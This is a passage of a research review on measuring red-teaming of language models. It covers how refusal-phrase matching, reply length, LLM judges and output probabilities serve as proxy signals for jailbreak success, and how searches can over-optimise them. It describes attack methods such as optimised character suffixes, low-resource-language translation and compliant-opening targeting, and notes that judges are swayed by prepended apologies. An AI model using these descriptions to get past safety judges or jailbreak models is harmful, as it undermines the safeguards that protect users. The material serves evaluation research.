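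Labeling replies by hand still takes a lot of time. Suppose one method gets harmful replies 10% of the time and another 5%. For that difference to reach four standard errors, people would have to label about 880 randomly chosen replies from each method. At a minute per reply, that is about 15 hours per method.

The comparison with a trial fails because a search repeatedly selects on the surrogate. A trial counts every randomised patient, whatever their blood test shows, while a search keeps only its highest-scoring inputs in each round. The closest medical equivalent would be a laboratory that tested thousands of compounds, kept those that suppressed the most extra heartbeats, modified them and tested them again, without ever checking whether anyone who took them had died.

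Selecting from many attempts turns a small error rate into a large one. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, independently each time. If a search makes 50 attempts at a request and every reply is harmless, there is still a 64% chance that the judge flags at least one. Real errors are less independent, but a search may find and exploit an input that reliably triggers one. Enough selection leads to over-optimisation, in which the signal keeps rising while real harm stalls or falls.

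Selection also makes the replies within a run depend on one another, because later inputs descend from a few earlier ones. Ten thousand replies from one run may therefore contain much less information than ten thousand patients. A convincing test of a proxy signal needs many separate runs that optimize for the signal about as strongly as the search it is meant to guide.

### When a score can replace a live test

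*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level validation to AI products. It studies product changes, such as a new prompt for a customer-support chatbot, rather than red-teaming, but the problem is similar. A company has a cheap score from an automated evaluation and wants to know when it can release a change without an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new or old version.

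Schultzberg distinguishes four kinds of validity:

- Output-level validity: the judge agrees with people about individual replies.
- Cross-system validity: the score ranks different models in the same order as people do.
- Unit-level validity: within one experiment, the score captures the whole effect of the change on the outcome, as Prentice required.
- Trial-level validity: across many changes, a gain in the score predicts a gain in the outcome.

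Developers usually validate their judges at the output or cross-system level. For example, Timm and colleagues compared their judge with human labels, which provides output-level evidence. But the decision to release a change depends on trial-level validity.

Schultzberg proves with a constructed example that unit-level validity doesn't imply trial-level validity. Every change in the example raises the score by one or two points and affects the outcome only through the score. A higher score improves the outcome for half of the changes and worsens it for the other half. The outcome always moves by exactly one point, regardless of the size of the score gain. Prentice's conditions hold in every experiment, yet the score gain doesn't predict whether the outcome will improve. Reply length could behave like this in red-teaming if some attack methods make replies longer by adding usable detail and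 others by adding an explanation of why the model won't help.

Trial-level validity doesn't imply unit-level validity either. Suppose each change raises the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, but both vary randomly and independently from one user to the next. Average score gains then predict average outcome gains perfectly. The capture condition still fails because a single user's score is noisy, so knowing whether that user got the new version helps to predict their outcome even when the score is known.

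#### How noise hides a good signal

To estimate trial-level R², a team needs records of past changes with both the score gain and the outcome gain. Both are estimates, and their noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example of a support chatbot, the true R² is 0.6. The real score gains have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points) and measurement adds a variance of 1, so 4/5 of the observed variation is real. The real outcome gains have a variance of only 0.09, and measurement adds another 0.09, so half of that variation is real. The observed R² is therefore

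0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team that relied on this figure might discard a useful score. Schultzberg corrects for the noise by subtracting its known variances before calculating R². In simulations with 200 past changes, where the true R² was 0.5 and both measurements contained as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected estimate averaged 0.53.

Noise could easily be this large in red-teaming. If people label 100 replies from each of two methods, and about 10% are harmful, the difference between the two harmful-reply rates has a standard error of about four percentage points. Many real differences between methods may be no larger.

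The correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. When Schultzberg simulated errors with a correlation of 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 was estimated at 0.98 on average. Errors can be correlated when both measurements come from the same data, and red-teaming studies typically score and label the same replies. A run that happens to draw unusually harmful replies will then look high on both measures. To avoid this, researchers could calculate the signal on one random sample of replies from each run and collect human labels on another.

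#### Ship, test or kill

Once a team has estimated the relationship, it can choose how much risk to accept. Under Schultzberg's rule, the team releases a change if the chance that it has no benefit or does harm is at most, say, 10%. The team abandons the change if the chance of a benefit is at most 10%, and runs an A/B test otherwise.

In the chatbot example, the average change raises the score by 0.5 percentage points and the outcome by 0.05. Each further point on the score predicts another 0.093 points on the outcome, so

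predicted outcome gain = 0.05 + 0.093 × (score gain − 0.5)

The true outcome gain varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest score gain that keeps the risk of a negative true outcome gain to 10%. Here it is 2.94, which predicts an outcome gain of 0.28. The team ships changes with score gains above 2.94 and rejects those below −3.02.

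With a fairly good score, 14% of changes ship under the rule, 6% are rejected, and the other 80% still need a live test. If R² falls to 0.3, the threshold rises to 4.84 points and fewer than 3% ship. The equivalent choices in red-teaming would be to adopt an attack method on its score alone, drop it, or have people read a sample of its replies. Schultzberg's figures suggest that most methods would need human review.

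The figures also assume that the team knows the relationship exactly. Schultzberg simulated teams that had to estimate it from 100 past changes and aimed for a risk of 5%. Most stayed well below that, but one in five exceeded it. The relationship may also change after the team starts relying on it. Since the team no longer tests the changes it ships, Schultzberg recommends auditing some of them at random.

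Pooling different kinds of change can also make a score look more predictive than it is. In one of Schultzberg's constructed cases, the score does not predict the outcome within either of two groups of changes, but one group has higher averages on both. Pooling the groups produces an R² of 0.81. Comparing very different AI models is an extreme form of this problem. A judge may correctly find that a heavily safeguarded model gives fewer harmful replies than one without safeguards, but may still misrank two similar attack methods on a single model.

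Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a media site that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. After exclusions, 183 headline changes remained. The language model GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often readers clicked. Measurement was good, with 93% of the observed variation in score gains and 74% of the variation in click gains being real, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The threshold for shipping was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so under the rule all 183 changes needed an A/B test.

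Clarity's failure to predict clicks is unsurprising, since a vague headline can tempt people to click, so the result is weak evidence against AI judges in general. But it shows that a precise score can be useless for a decision, and that the method can detect this.

### When the judge makes different errors on different methods

Averaging over more replies removes random noise, but a judge can also make systematic errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result. If h is the true share of harmful replies, then

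measured success rate = recall × h + false-positive rate × (1 − h)

where the false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags. If both rates are the same for two attack methods, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by recall minus the false-positive rate. The gap shrinks, but the better method still comes out ahead as long as the judge does better than chance.

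This is no longer guaranteed when the error rates differ. Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.9 for two methods. Method A produces harmful replies 10% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its harmless replies. Method B produces harmful replies only 5% of the time, but its harmless replies confuse the judge, which flags 15% of them. The measured rates are:

- Method A: 0.9 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 10.8%
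- Method B: 0.9 × 5% + 0.15 × 95% = 18.8%

Method B finds half as much harm as method A but scores almost twice as high. It would outscore method A even with a false-positive rate of just 7%. A search that used this judge to compare the methods would choose the worse one, and a larger sample would only make the wrong choice look more certain.

Much smaller differences can matter when two versions are close. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a change improves quality by two percentage points, but the judge's recall is three points lower for the new version's replies, so the measured effect is −0.25 points. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two target models. Both models give harmful replies half the time, but the judge makes a different mix of false positives and false negatives on each, so the measured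 rates are 46% and 60%.

Researchers have seen uneven judging errors in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite one team whose judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, which rarely happened with other models. They also suspect that attacks using strings of nonsense characters get inflated scores, because the confused replies these attacks provoke can fool a judge. Wan and colleagues found a case in which the choice of judge changed which of two models looked more robust.

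If testers know the error rates for each method, they can correct the result by turning the formula around:

h = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For method B, this gives (18.75% − 15%) / (90% − 15%) = 5%, the true value. Testers therefore need human labels from every method they compare, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each method and target model. For a rough check, 200 harmless replies from each method are enough. With that many, a false-positive rate of 15% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so testers can easily distinguish it from 2%.

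## Refusal phrases and reply length as signs of success

Refusal phrases and reply length take the least computation of any signals, because a few lines of code can check either one without calling another model. Both mainly show whether the target model declined the request. Refusals are usually short and usually contain stock wording, so a long reply without such wording is probably not a refusal, but it may still be a joke, a misunderstanding or nonsense.

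### What phrase matching measures

Phrase matching checks each reply against a list of phrases that models use when they refuse. A reply that contains any of them counts as a refusal, and any other reply counts as a successful attack. The method doesn't check whether the reply answers the request or even makes sense.

Wan and colleagues print a commonly used list of 37 phrases. Most are obvious, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but the list also includes "never", "is not" and "Hello!". A reply counts as a refusal if it contains any of these phrases with the same capitalization. A refusal worded "That isn't something I'll help with" contains none of them, so it counts as a success. A fake news story claiming that a vaccine "is not safe" counts as a refusal. Long harmful replies are probably the most likely to be mistaken for refusals because they have more chances to contain a listed phrase.

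Wan and colleagues also looked at how often researchers rely on such lists. In June 2025 they searched the main computing and AI venues, found 433 papers, and kept 76 that red-team text-based models or agents. Fourteen of the 76 used phrase matching, 39 used classifiers, 35 used language-model judges and 13 used human annotation, often in combination. Twenty-three papers gave no definition of harm, and only five wrote their own definition. A paper that uses phrase matching without defining harm in effect counts any reply that lacks the listed phrases as harmful.

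*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still counts a reply as a successful attack if it contains none of about 30 refusal patterns.

### Eight evaluators on the same replies

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of evaluator matters by scoring the same replies with phrase matching, three classifiers and a GPT-4o judge with four different sets of instructions. The 2,080 replies came from two small open models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each given the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, under two attacks. One attack adds an optimised string of characters to the request, and the other alters the model to suppress refusals.

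The first author labelled all 1,040 replies to the character-string attack, using a criterion written after a pilot and not changed afterwards. For serious requests, such as weapons or hacking, a reply was a success if it agreed and gave steps toward the goal, even if the steps wouldn't fully work. One reply that agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a recipe for a sauce was therefore a failure. For milder requests, such as fake news, the content had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes were failures. By this standard, 48 replies were harmful.

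The recall and precision figures below follow from the errors that Wan and colleagues counted:

| Evaluator | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies wrongly added | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 7 | 27 | 85% | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 | 94% | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 35 | 45 | 27% | 22% |
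| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale | 16 | 16 | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe | 10 | 12 | 79% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale with written criteria | 7 | 24 | 85% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no with written criteria | 9 | 8 | 81% | 83% |

Phrase matching flagged 68 replies as successes, of which 41 were harmful, a precision of 60%. It was wrong about 34 of all 1,040 replies, an error rate of 3.3%. That rate is low because most of the replies were easy to classify, and all eight evaluators rejected 918 of them. A program that called every reply harmless would have had an error rate of just 4.6% without finding any of the harmful ones. Precision is a better guide than error rate to what a search will end up with, because a search keeps the replies that its signal flags.

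Phrase matching still agreed with the human labels more closely than the HarmBench classifier or the GPT-4o judge with a 1–5 scale did. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.69, compared with 0.65 for each of those two. The yes-or-no judge with written criteria did best, at 0.81. These comparisons are rough. With only 48 harmful replies, the 95% confidence interval for phrase matching runs from about 73% to 93% for recall and from about 48% to 71% for precision. The labels also come from one person, and other annotators might label some replies differently.

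Phrase matching probably undercounted the successes of the attack that suppresses refusals. It put the success rate at 76.5% of requests on one model and 83.1% on the other, while all the other evaluators except OpenAI Moderation gave figures between 86.5% and 97.1%. Nobody labelled these replies by hand, but if 90% of them were harmful, a recall of 85% would produce a measured rate of about 77%. By contrast, phrase matching overstated the success rate of the weak attack, at 6.5% of replies compared with 4.6% by the human labels.

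### Bigger errors on other models

The size of these errors differs on other models. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran a similar character-string attack ten times per request on three open models. They scored the replies by phrase matching and with GPT-4o as judge. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attack succeeded on 93.3% of requests by phrase matching and 62.6% according to GPT-4o, so at least about a third of the phrase-matching successes were replies that GPT-4o did not consider harmful. On Llama-3.2-1B the figures were 68.7% and 39.9%.

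No person labelled these replies, so some of the gap may come from errors by the judge, GPT-4o. Its errors could explain the whole gap on Qwen only if it missed about a third of the harmful replies. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, one of the four GPT-4o judges missed that many, but the other three missed only 15% to 21%. The judge's errors therefore probably explain only part of the gap.

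On the third model, GPT-OSS-20B, phrase matching failed almost completely. This model writes out its reasoning before it answers and rarely uses a stock refusal, so the absence of one is weak evidence that an attack succeeded. Tan and colleagues reported only the judge's figure for this model, 4.0%.

They also tried a modified search that accepts some slightly worse candidates in the hope of finding better ones later. On Llama-3.2-1B, this raised the phrase-matching rate from 68.7% to 73.6%, while the judge's rate barely changed. The increase is no larger than the variation between runs, so this is only a hint that improving the search raises the phrase-matching rate more than the judge's rate.

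### Replies that neither refuse nor help

In 2024, many papers reported success rates near 100% for their jailbreaks, inputs designed to get a model past its safety training. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a jailbreak that translated forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic. Its developers had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 and printed the start of a reply that looked like bomb-making instructions. Souly and colleagues read complete replies and found them mostly empty or incoherent, with no usable information about explosives.

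They then had five paid labellers rate 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully successful). They used the median rating for each reply. On average, phrase matching scored the replies 0.48 higher than the labellers did, the largest overestimate of any evaluator tested.

Phrase matching was also bad at identifying which jailbreaks worked. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rank correlation between its ordering and the labellers' was −0.39, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. A tester who chose jailbreaks by phrase matching would have tended to pick the less harmful ones.

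The evaluator that Souly and colleagues built instead, also called StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is. It then calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The evaluator rescales the other two ratings, specificity and convincingness, from a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale. A reply rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.38. A rambling reply scores 0, the same as a refusal, if it gets the lowest rating on both. This version's scores differed from the labellers' ratings by only 0.01 on average, and its ordering of the jailbreaks had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

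The conversion is easy to overlook. The documentation for *StrongREJECT* in the UK government's collection of evaluations lists a score range of 0 to 5. If the ratings stay on their original scale, a refusal scores 0 and a useless reply that doesn't refuse scores 1, so the score again slightly rewards replies just for not refusing.

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks produce empty replies because they make the model less capable. To separate ability from willingness, they ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful questions even without a jailbreak, so any drop in its scores had to come from the jailbreaks interfering with its ability to answer. They also put ordinary multiple-choice exam questions into the same jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended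 to damage the answers most. A search that treats the absence of refusal phrases as success may therefore favour inputs that impair the model over inputs that get useful answers from it.

A model's willingness to help is worth measuring even when it botches the answer, because a more capable model with the same weakness in its safeguards might give a good one. This is one defence of phrase matching, but the absence of a refusal phrase doesn't show that the model was willing to help. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found that published studies variously define success as not refusing, making a real attempt, or fulfilling the harmful objective. They could not always reproduce published success rates, partly because of these differences. Researchers may reasonably choose the loosest definition if they say so.

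### The same signal across eight attacks

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests each, and counted a request as a success if any reply to it passed. When attacks translated the request into a language with little training data, phrase matching counted successes on 144 of 150 request-and-model pairs (96.0%), while a language-model judge following the StrongREJECT instructions counted 4 (2.7%). They then read 50 of the replies and found that in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English, treating it as a translation exercise and neither refusing nor agreeing to help.

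The translation attacks ranked first by phrase matching and last according to the judge. Across all eight attacks, the average success rates from the two evaluators have a rank correlation of about −0.46. A search needs this kind of run-level comparison, and the result agrees in direction with that of Souly and colleagues. But it is weak evidence by itself, because eight attacks are too few to establish a negative relationship, and without the translation attacks the correlation is only about −0.2. Also, no one systematically checked the judge against human labels in this setting.

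Phrase matching also stops distinguishing between attacks once refusals become rare. On the Vicuna model, four of the eight attacks scored between 96% and 100% by phrase matching, but according to the judge, the same four succeeded on 6% to 64% of requests. A search guided by refusal phrases would have given the best and worst of these attacks nearly the same score.

With enough attempts, phrase matching can show success without any attack. Llama 2 recognisably refused all 50 requests when asked each one once. When Nguyen and colleagues asked each unmodified request 100 times, every request got at least one reply without a listed phrase, so the success rate by phrase matching was 100%. The rate was 50% by the judge's verdicts and about 42% by one researcher's informal reading. Repetition did find real failures, but phrase matching counted about twice as many.

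### Why harmful replies tend to be longer

Reply length is an even simpler signal. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes how safety training has traditionally taught models to give nearly the same short reply to very different harmful requests. A typical refusal, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", is eight words long. An answer to the same request may need a list of materials, several steps and advice on what can go wrong, so a longer reply is more likely to be an answer.

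Few published studies measure how reply length relates to compliance. The most direct is *VerbosityGuard*, a workshop draft that compares 798 replies that complied with a harmful request and 953 that refused, from 51 models. The compliant replies averaged 1,356 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 857 for refusals. In a random pair of one compliant reply and one refusal, the compliant reply is longer about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 89% for the model with the clearest difference, but no better than chance for some groups of models.

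The evidence that compliant replies are longer is weak. The labels came partly from simple rules and partly from language models, one of them very small, and they record compliance, not harm. The comparison also leaves out the difficult cases, 421 replies that complied only in part. Their average length, 941 tokens, was much closer to that of the refusals. The draft supports the claim that compliant replies tend to be longer, which is plausible anyway, but it doesn't establish how much longer.

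### Where length and harm come apart

Refusals are getting longer. OpenAI's safe-completion method, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe, trains a model to be as helpful as it can within the safety rules. During training each reply earns

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe reply earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but not very helpful, so the model can earn more by explaining why it won't answer and suggesting alternatives.

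Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with a request for technical details about setting off fireworks. An older model, o3, answered one version in full and gave a more suspicious version the standard eight-word refusal. GPT-5, trained with the new method, refused even the first version, but its reply was more than 150 words long and included safety standards to consult and offers of other help. A search that rewards length would count this refusal as progress. Phrase matching would still catch it, because it begins with "Sorry". *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader shift in safety research from bare refusals toward explanations and safer alternatives, so length will probably become a weaker signal with newer models.

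Length is also a poor guide among replies that do comply. In *Speak Easy*, Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite each of ten harmful replies in 16 versions, one for each combination of four properties: whether the reply was actionable, informative, coherent and concise. Twenty people then judged how harmful the 160 versions were. In a regression of these judgments on the four properties, informativeness had a coefficient of 0.45, actionability 0.11 and conciseness 0.00, so a reply's length did not affect its predicted harm if its content stayed the same.

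The experiment is small, and the annotators agreed less about conciseness than about any other property, so it could have missed a weak effect. It is still a better test than a comparison of ordinary replies, because the researchers varied length separately from content. Ordinarily the two are correlated, since an informative reply usually takes more words. They stop being correlated if a search adds words without adding information, for example by getting the model to repeat itself or pile up disclaimers.

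A required format can reverse the relationship between reply length and success. When an attack requires the answer as code or structured data, a compliant reply may be a few compact lines, while a refusal still includes a paragraph of explanation. *VerbosityGuard* reports this reversal in 205 replies from eight models, though with the same uncertain labels. Some harmful answers, such as a leaked phone number, are shorter than a polite refusal in any format.

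*HauntAttack* (2025) compared average reply length with average risk score for several sizes of the DeepSeek-R1 model. Under some attacks, the stronger models wrote longer replies and got higher risk scores. Under others, they got lower risk scores but only sometimes wrote shorter replies. *HauntAttack* attributes the difference to whether the model recognised the harmful intent. If that explanation is right, a tester can't measure how length relates to risk on one attack and assume the same relationship holds for the next.

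### Length bias in automated scoring

A judge can later weed out replies that are merely long only if it doesn't favor length itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave the name verbosity bias to a judge's preference for longer replies even when they are less clear or accurate. Every judge it tested was somewhat vulnerable to answers padded with repeated list items, though GPT-4 was much less so than the others.

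Reward models, which score replies to train chatbots, have a similar bias. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) cites three earlier studies that found it. But length alone doesn't guarantee a high score. In the paper's tests of a leading reward model, random strings of 2,048 tokens averaged −3.4, while good answers from GPT-5 averaged +17.5.

Length affects more recent judges differently. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of replies, one a padded version of the other. Three preferred the padded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. In a small test by Nguyen and colleagues, padding raised two judges' quality ratings by about 0.2 points out of 10 and lowered a third judge's by about 0.3. These results concern general quality, so they may not apply to judgments of harm.

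Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models to judge which of two replies was safer, using 2,303 pairs of replies to safety-related prompts. Rewording one side's replies to make them longer without changing their meaning shifted that side's share of wins by less than 2.5 percentage points for every judge. Length had more effect when a judge compared a reply with a longer version of itself. The correct answer was a tie, but several judges called the longer version less safe, GPT-4 Turbo by a margin of 25 points. A search for harmful replies could exploit that tendency by adding words.

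Apologies had a much larger effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added a sentence of apology and refusal to the start of a reply and left the rest unchanged, including any harmful content. Nine of the 11 judges rated the new version safer than the original, by margins of 39 to 97 points. The effect was at most 15 points when the two replies came from different models. Phrase matching has the same flaw, since it counts any reply with an apology as a refusal. Replacing a phrase list with a language-model judge therefore doesn't fully remove the influence of stock phrases, and a judge's agreement with phrase matching may only mean that the same apology affected both.

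### What a search for longer replies would find

Length can predict harm quite well across all replies and not at all among the replies that matter. In this invented example, a target model gives 1,000 replies to harmful requests, and a tester divides them at 200 words:

| | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 630 replies, 0 harmful | 70 replies, 0 harmful |
| Other replies | 60 replies, 24 harmful (40%) | 240 replies, 96 harmful (40%) |
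| All replies | 690 replies, 24 harmful (3.5%) | 310 replies, 96 harmful (31%) |

Long replies are about nine times as likely to be harmful as short ones, but only because refusals are usually short and never harmful. Among replies that aren't refusals, 40% are harmful whether they are short or long. A tester who saw only the bottom row would mistake length for a useful signal. This resembles the first of the four ways a medical surrogate can fail, in which the disease causes both the surrogate and the outcome. Here, compliance makes a reply longer and makes harm possible, but the extra words do not cause the harm.

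Suppose the search compares two ways of changing its inputs. Method A gets the model to answer 100 of the requests it had refused in a short reply. The new answers resemble the existing ones, so 80 of them are long and 40 are harmful. Method B gets the model to add long explanations to 300 of its short refusals and changes nothing else.

| | Long replies | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 310 | 120 |
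| Method A | 390 | 160 |
| Method B | 610 | 120 |

A search that rewards length will select method B, which finds no additional harm, over method A, which finds 40 more harmful replies. The table of 1,000 replies doesn't show this, because it describes how length varies when nobody is trying to change it. Prentice's capture condition also fails, because the chance of harm at a given length depends on which method produced the reply.

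Adding phrase matching helps only while the model still refuses some requests. If the search rejects every reply that contains a refusal phrase, method B gains nothing from longer refusals that still contain one. The search then has to turn refusals into answers, which can raise the harmful share from 12% toward 40%. Once no refusals are left, longer replies are no more harmful than shorter ones, so the search can keep raising its score by making the model ramble while the harmful share stays at 40%. If rambling makes the answers less useful, as many jailbreaks seem to do, the real result gets worse while the score improves.

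### Using refusals as a first filter

Phrase matching is more useful for discarding replies than for counting them as successes. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, it would have cut the number of replies to review from 1,040 to 68 and kept 41 of the 48 harmful ones. Only 7 of the 972 discarded replies (0.7%) were harmful. At a minute per reply, the review would take a little over an hour instead of 17 hours.

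Matching refusal phrases can also correct the errors of a more complex evaluator. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 replies from Llama-3, mostly because it scored each reply without the request and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Phrase matching identified 32 of the 34 as refusals. The false flags had made Llama-3 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-2, with success rates of 7.7% and 3.5%, although the human labels showed little difference.

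The project Failure-First, which also produced *VerbosityGuard*, reports a similar asymmetry. It scored 1,154 test records with simple rules based on refusal phrases and signs of compliance, such as step-by-step formatting. A language model then confirmed 95% of the refusal labels but only 12% of the compliance labels, and the overall success rate fell from 36.2% to 15.9%. These figures are of uncertain value because the second grader was a very small model that the project had not calibrated against human labels. They also don't fit together easily, since 12% of 36.2% is only about 4%, well below 15.9%. The results are consistent with the better evidence but add little to it.

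Several scoring systems use refusals in this limited role. StrongREJECT gives a refusal a score of zero and rates the content of everything else. Chan and colleagues first check for refusal phrases and then score the remaining replies by the geometric mean of two ratings:

score = √(actionability × informativeness)

Maple and colleagues also start with refusal detection, but treat it as an intermediate step. Their evaluator gives a clear refusal zero on both of its scales. It rates all other replies separately on whether they treat the harmful behaviour as acceptable and whether they give practical help. A reply needs some of both to score well. A reply can condemn a crime and still explain how to commit it, so a disapproving tone doesn't make it harmless.

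Those mixed replies are the main weakness of a phrase filter. A reply that begins "I'm sorry, but I can't recommend this" and then gives full instructions will never reach the judge. A search that uses the filter will also avoid attacks that tend to produce such replies. Maple and colleagues look for a substantive refusal, not just an apology, but this requires a language model, which uses most of the computation that the filter saves.

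A phrase filter discards fewer harmful replies when the model rarely uses stock refusals. Nearly every reply from GPT-OSS-20B would pass the filter, so the tester would lose few harmful replies but save almost no work. Removing everyday expressions such as "never" and "is not" from the phrase list also makes the filter discard fewer harmful replies, but it lets more harmless ones through.

Length is a worse filter. At 661 tokens, the cut-off that *VerbosityGuard* calls optimal, it would discard 37% of the compliant replies and still pass 37% of the refusals. A cut-off of 400 tokens would discard fewer compliant replies (24%) but pass about half of the refusals.

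## The probability of a chosen output

A search can check refusal phrases and reply length only after the target model has written a reply, but it can measure output probability without one. The tester picks a piece of text in advance and measures how likely the model is to write it in response to a given input.

### How the score works

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and everything written so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these token probabilities, and researchers usually work with its logarithm. For an input x and a chosen text y of L tokens,

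log p(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, L

If a text has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01 and its log-probability is −4.6. A log-probability closer to zero means the text is more likely.

The score is continuous, so a search can rank two inputs that both fail to elicit the chosen text. It also takes little compute, because the model can process the input and the text together in a single pass, without sampling any replies. The score also reflects behaviour that is too rare to observe in samples. Suppose a change to the input raises the probability of a text from one in a billion to one in ten million. A tester who sampled 1,000 replies before and after the change would almost certainly never see the text, but its log-probability would rise by 4.6. The tester does need access to the model's probabilities, which developers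 of closed models don't always provide.

Ideally, a search would use the probability that the reply will be harmful in any way. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible reply. Even a small model such as GPT-2 Small, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. Using the probability of one chosen text replaces that sum with a single term, so the score depends on which text the tester picks.

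### A compliant opening as a stand-in for harm

Many searches pick a compliant opening, a few words in which the model agrees to the request. Like phrase matching, this judges a reply by its stock wording. The chance of a harmful reply then splits into two parts:

P(harm) = P(opening) × P(harm | opening) + P(other start) × P(harm | other start)

The search raises P(opening) and has no direct influence on the other terms. In this invented example, it succeeds at that and finds less harm:

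| | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the opening | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Chance of harm once the opening appears | 0.8 | 0.005 |
| Product | 0.008 | 0.0045 |

The opening becomes 90 times as likely, but the chance of a harmful reply that begins with it falls by almost half. Replies that start differently don't make up the loss. If one in 1,000 of them is harmful, the total probability of a harmful reply falls from about 0.0090 to 0.0046.

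The second factor can fall this far because the search changes why the model agrees. Before the search, the model rarely agreed to the request, but when it did, it usually went on to answer. The search can find an input that makes the model likely to begin with certain words whatever comes next, and the model may then refuse, joke or change the subject.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) encountered a harmless version of this problem in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. They trained one language model to write inputs that make another produce a given text, with the log-probability of that text as the reward. For the text "over the lazy dog", an instruction to repeat the phrase scores well, and so does the input "The quick brown fox jumps". Some of the trained models ended up asking for repetition almost every time. Li and colleagues consider that a valid strategy,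 but they wanted others too, so they penalised strategies found in earlier rounds.

A tester who looked only at replies from before the search would think the opening an excellent signal of harm, since harm follows it 80% of the time and follows other openings 0.1% of the time. Despite this strong association, the search makes the opening more likely and harm less likely, as in the surrogate paradox.

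The example is deliberately extreme. The product falls only if the second factor shrinks by a larger multiple than the first grows, which here means more than ninetyfold. If the second factor had fallen only to 0.1, the product would have risen to 0.09, about 11 times its starting value. So a search for compliant openings can find real harm, but its score may be a poor guide to which inputs work best. Liao and Sun reported in *AmpleGCG* (2024) that the candidate with the best score could fail while candidates with worse scores succeeded.

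Testers can measure the second factor directly. They start the reply with the opening, let the model continue it 200 times, and label the results. In the example, about 160 continuations would be harmful before the search and about one after it. This requires some of the sampling that the score was meant to avoid.

### When the chosen text is itself the harm

The tester can instead choose a text that would be harmful in itself, such as a private phone number. Then no second factor is needed, because writing the text is the behaviour of concern. The score also becomes a floor:

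P(harm) ≥ P(chosen text)

If a search raises the probability of the phone number to 0.5, the model discloses it at least half the time. Raising the probability of a compliant opening to 0.5 doesn't guarantee any harmful output. However, a high probability for the number doesn't mean the model has disclosed anything new if the input already contains the number and asks the model to repeat it.

With a text like this, testers can ask how often a failure happens as well as whether it can happen. Red-teaming can find an input that triggers a failure, but as Yang and colleagues point out, that doesn't show how frequent the failure is.

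Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied an early, simplified version of the question. They estimated the probability that a particular token would be a model's top choice for the next token, using language models with one, two or four layers and inputs drawn from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. To find the true frequencies, they ran each model on more than four billion inputs from each distribution, then selected tokens with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model calls, so plain sampling would almost always have found nothing.

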